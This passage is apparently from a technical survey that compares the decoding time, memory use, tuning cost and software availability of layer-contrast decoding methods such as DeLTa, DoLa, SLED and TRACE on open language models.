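He and colleagues call DeLTa's extra decoding time acceptable, but at the measured speeds a 500-token answer from Llama-3.1-8B would take 77 seconds instead of 15. The readouts can't explain most of this increase, because even 31 separate reads of the output matrix would add only about 42 milliseconds per token on the slower of the two GPUs, and the measured increase is 124. Mistral's output matrix is a quarter of the size of Llama's, yet Mistral slows down by almost as much, 98 milliseconds per token. The code that fits the lines is a more likely cause, and if so, a better implementation could be many times faster.

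The mild slowdown on Qwen is the least reliable of the three. At 5.8 milliseconds per token, a model would produce 172 tokens per second, but the paper reports 374.7. Reading the weights of a 7B model also takes at least 14 milliseconds on either GPU. The Qwen test therefore probably processed several texts at once, and its ratio isn't comparable with the other two.

TRACE needs one pass through the model for each candidate answer, as does ordinary multiple-choice scoring. Ranade therefore attributes the slowdown to the additional readouts, which cover every layer and every token of every answer. TRACE added an average of 0.59 seconds per question. An application without a fixed list of answers would also have to generate the candidates first, which the measured times don't include.

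Some methods contrast two runs of the model instead of two layers. In *Revisit What You See*, one such method, Visual Contrastive Decoding, took 51.7 milliseconds per token on LLaVA-1.5-7B, twice as long as greedy decoding. DoLa, which contrasts layers, took 34.2 milliseconds. So a well-programmed layer method is faster than running the model twice.

### Memory

The hidden states need little memory. One hidden state from each layer of LLaMA-2-7B takes about 260 kilobytes in total, compared with 13 gigabytes for the weights. Full readouts from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B take about 16 megabytes with 32-bit numbers. That is still small for one text, but 128 texts at once would need 2.1 gigabytes.

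Scoring a fixed text, as in FACTOR or TRACE, requires readouts at every position. Keeping them all for a 1,000-token passage would take 16 gigabytes, more than the model's weights, so a program has to process the passage in pieces or discard readouts it no longer needs. He et al. report using 15 to 40 gigabytes of GPU memory across their experiments, but they don't separate the memory used by DeLTa from that used by the model.

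### Tuning

Most of the methods need labelled examples to choose their settings. Chen and colleagues give four layers and three strengths as a typical range for Activation Decoding on the 7B model. That makes 12 combinations, the same number as for DeLTa. Zhang and colleagues set aside about 5 per cent of the data in the multiple-choice tests to choose SLED's two settings.

The time needed to search for good settings depends on the task. The text of multiple-choice questions is fixed, so a program can save the readouts and try every setting on them. When the model generates answers, each setting can change the text, so the model has to write every answer again. For DeLTa with Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, trying 12 combinations on 82 questions with up to 50 tokens per answer takes at most about 49,000 tokens, or up to two hours at the measured speed. That is manageable for one search, but He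 and colleagues repeated the search for each model and benchmark.

### Access and software

All of these methods need the hidden states of intermediate layers and the output matrix. A company that offers a closed model can apply them, but people who use the model through the company's interface can't, because they normally receive only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few top tokens. Rashtchian and Juan therefore recommend SLED for open models.

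DoLa is the easiest to use, because Hugging Face's Transformers library, a common tool for running open models, added it as a generation option in 2024. SLED, Activation Decoding and DeLTa have public research code, but it may not support newer models, as Zhang and colleagues found with SLED in the ActLCD tests. Systems built to serve many users quickly usually compute logits only from the last layer. Adding a new sampling rule to such a system is fairly simple, but a layer-based method also requires changes to the code that runs the model.
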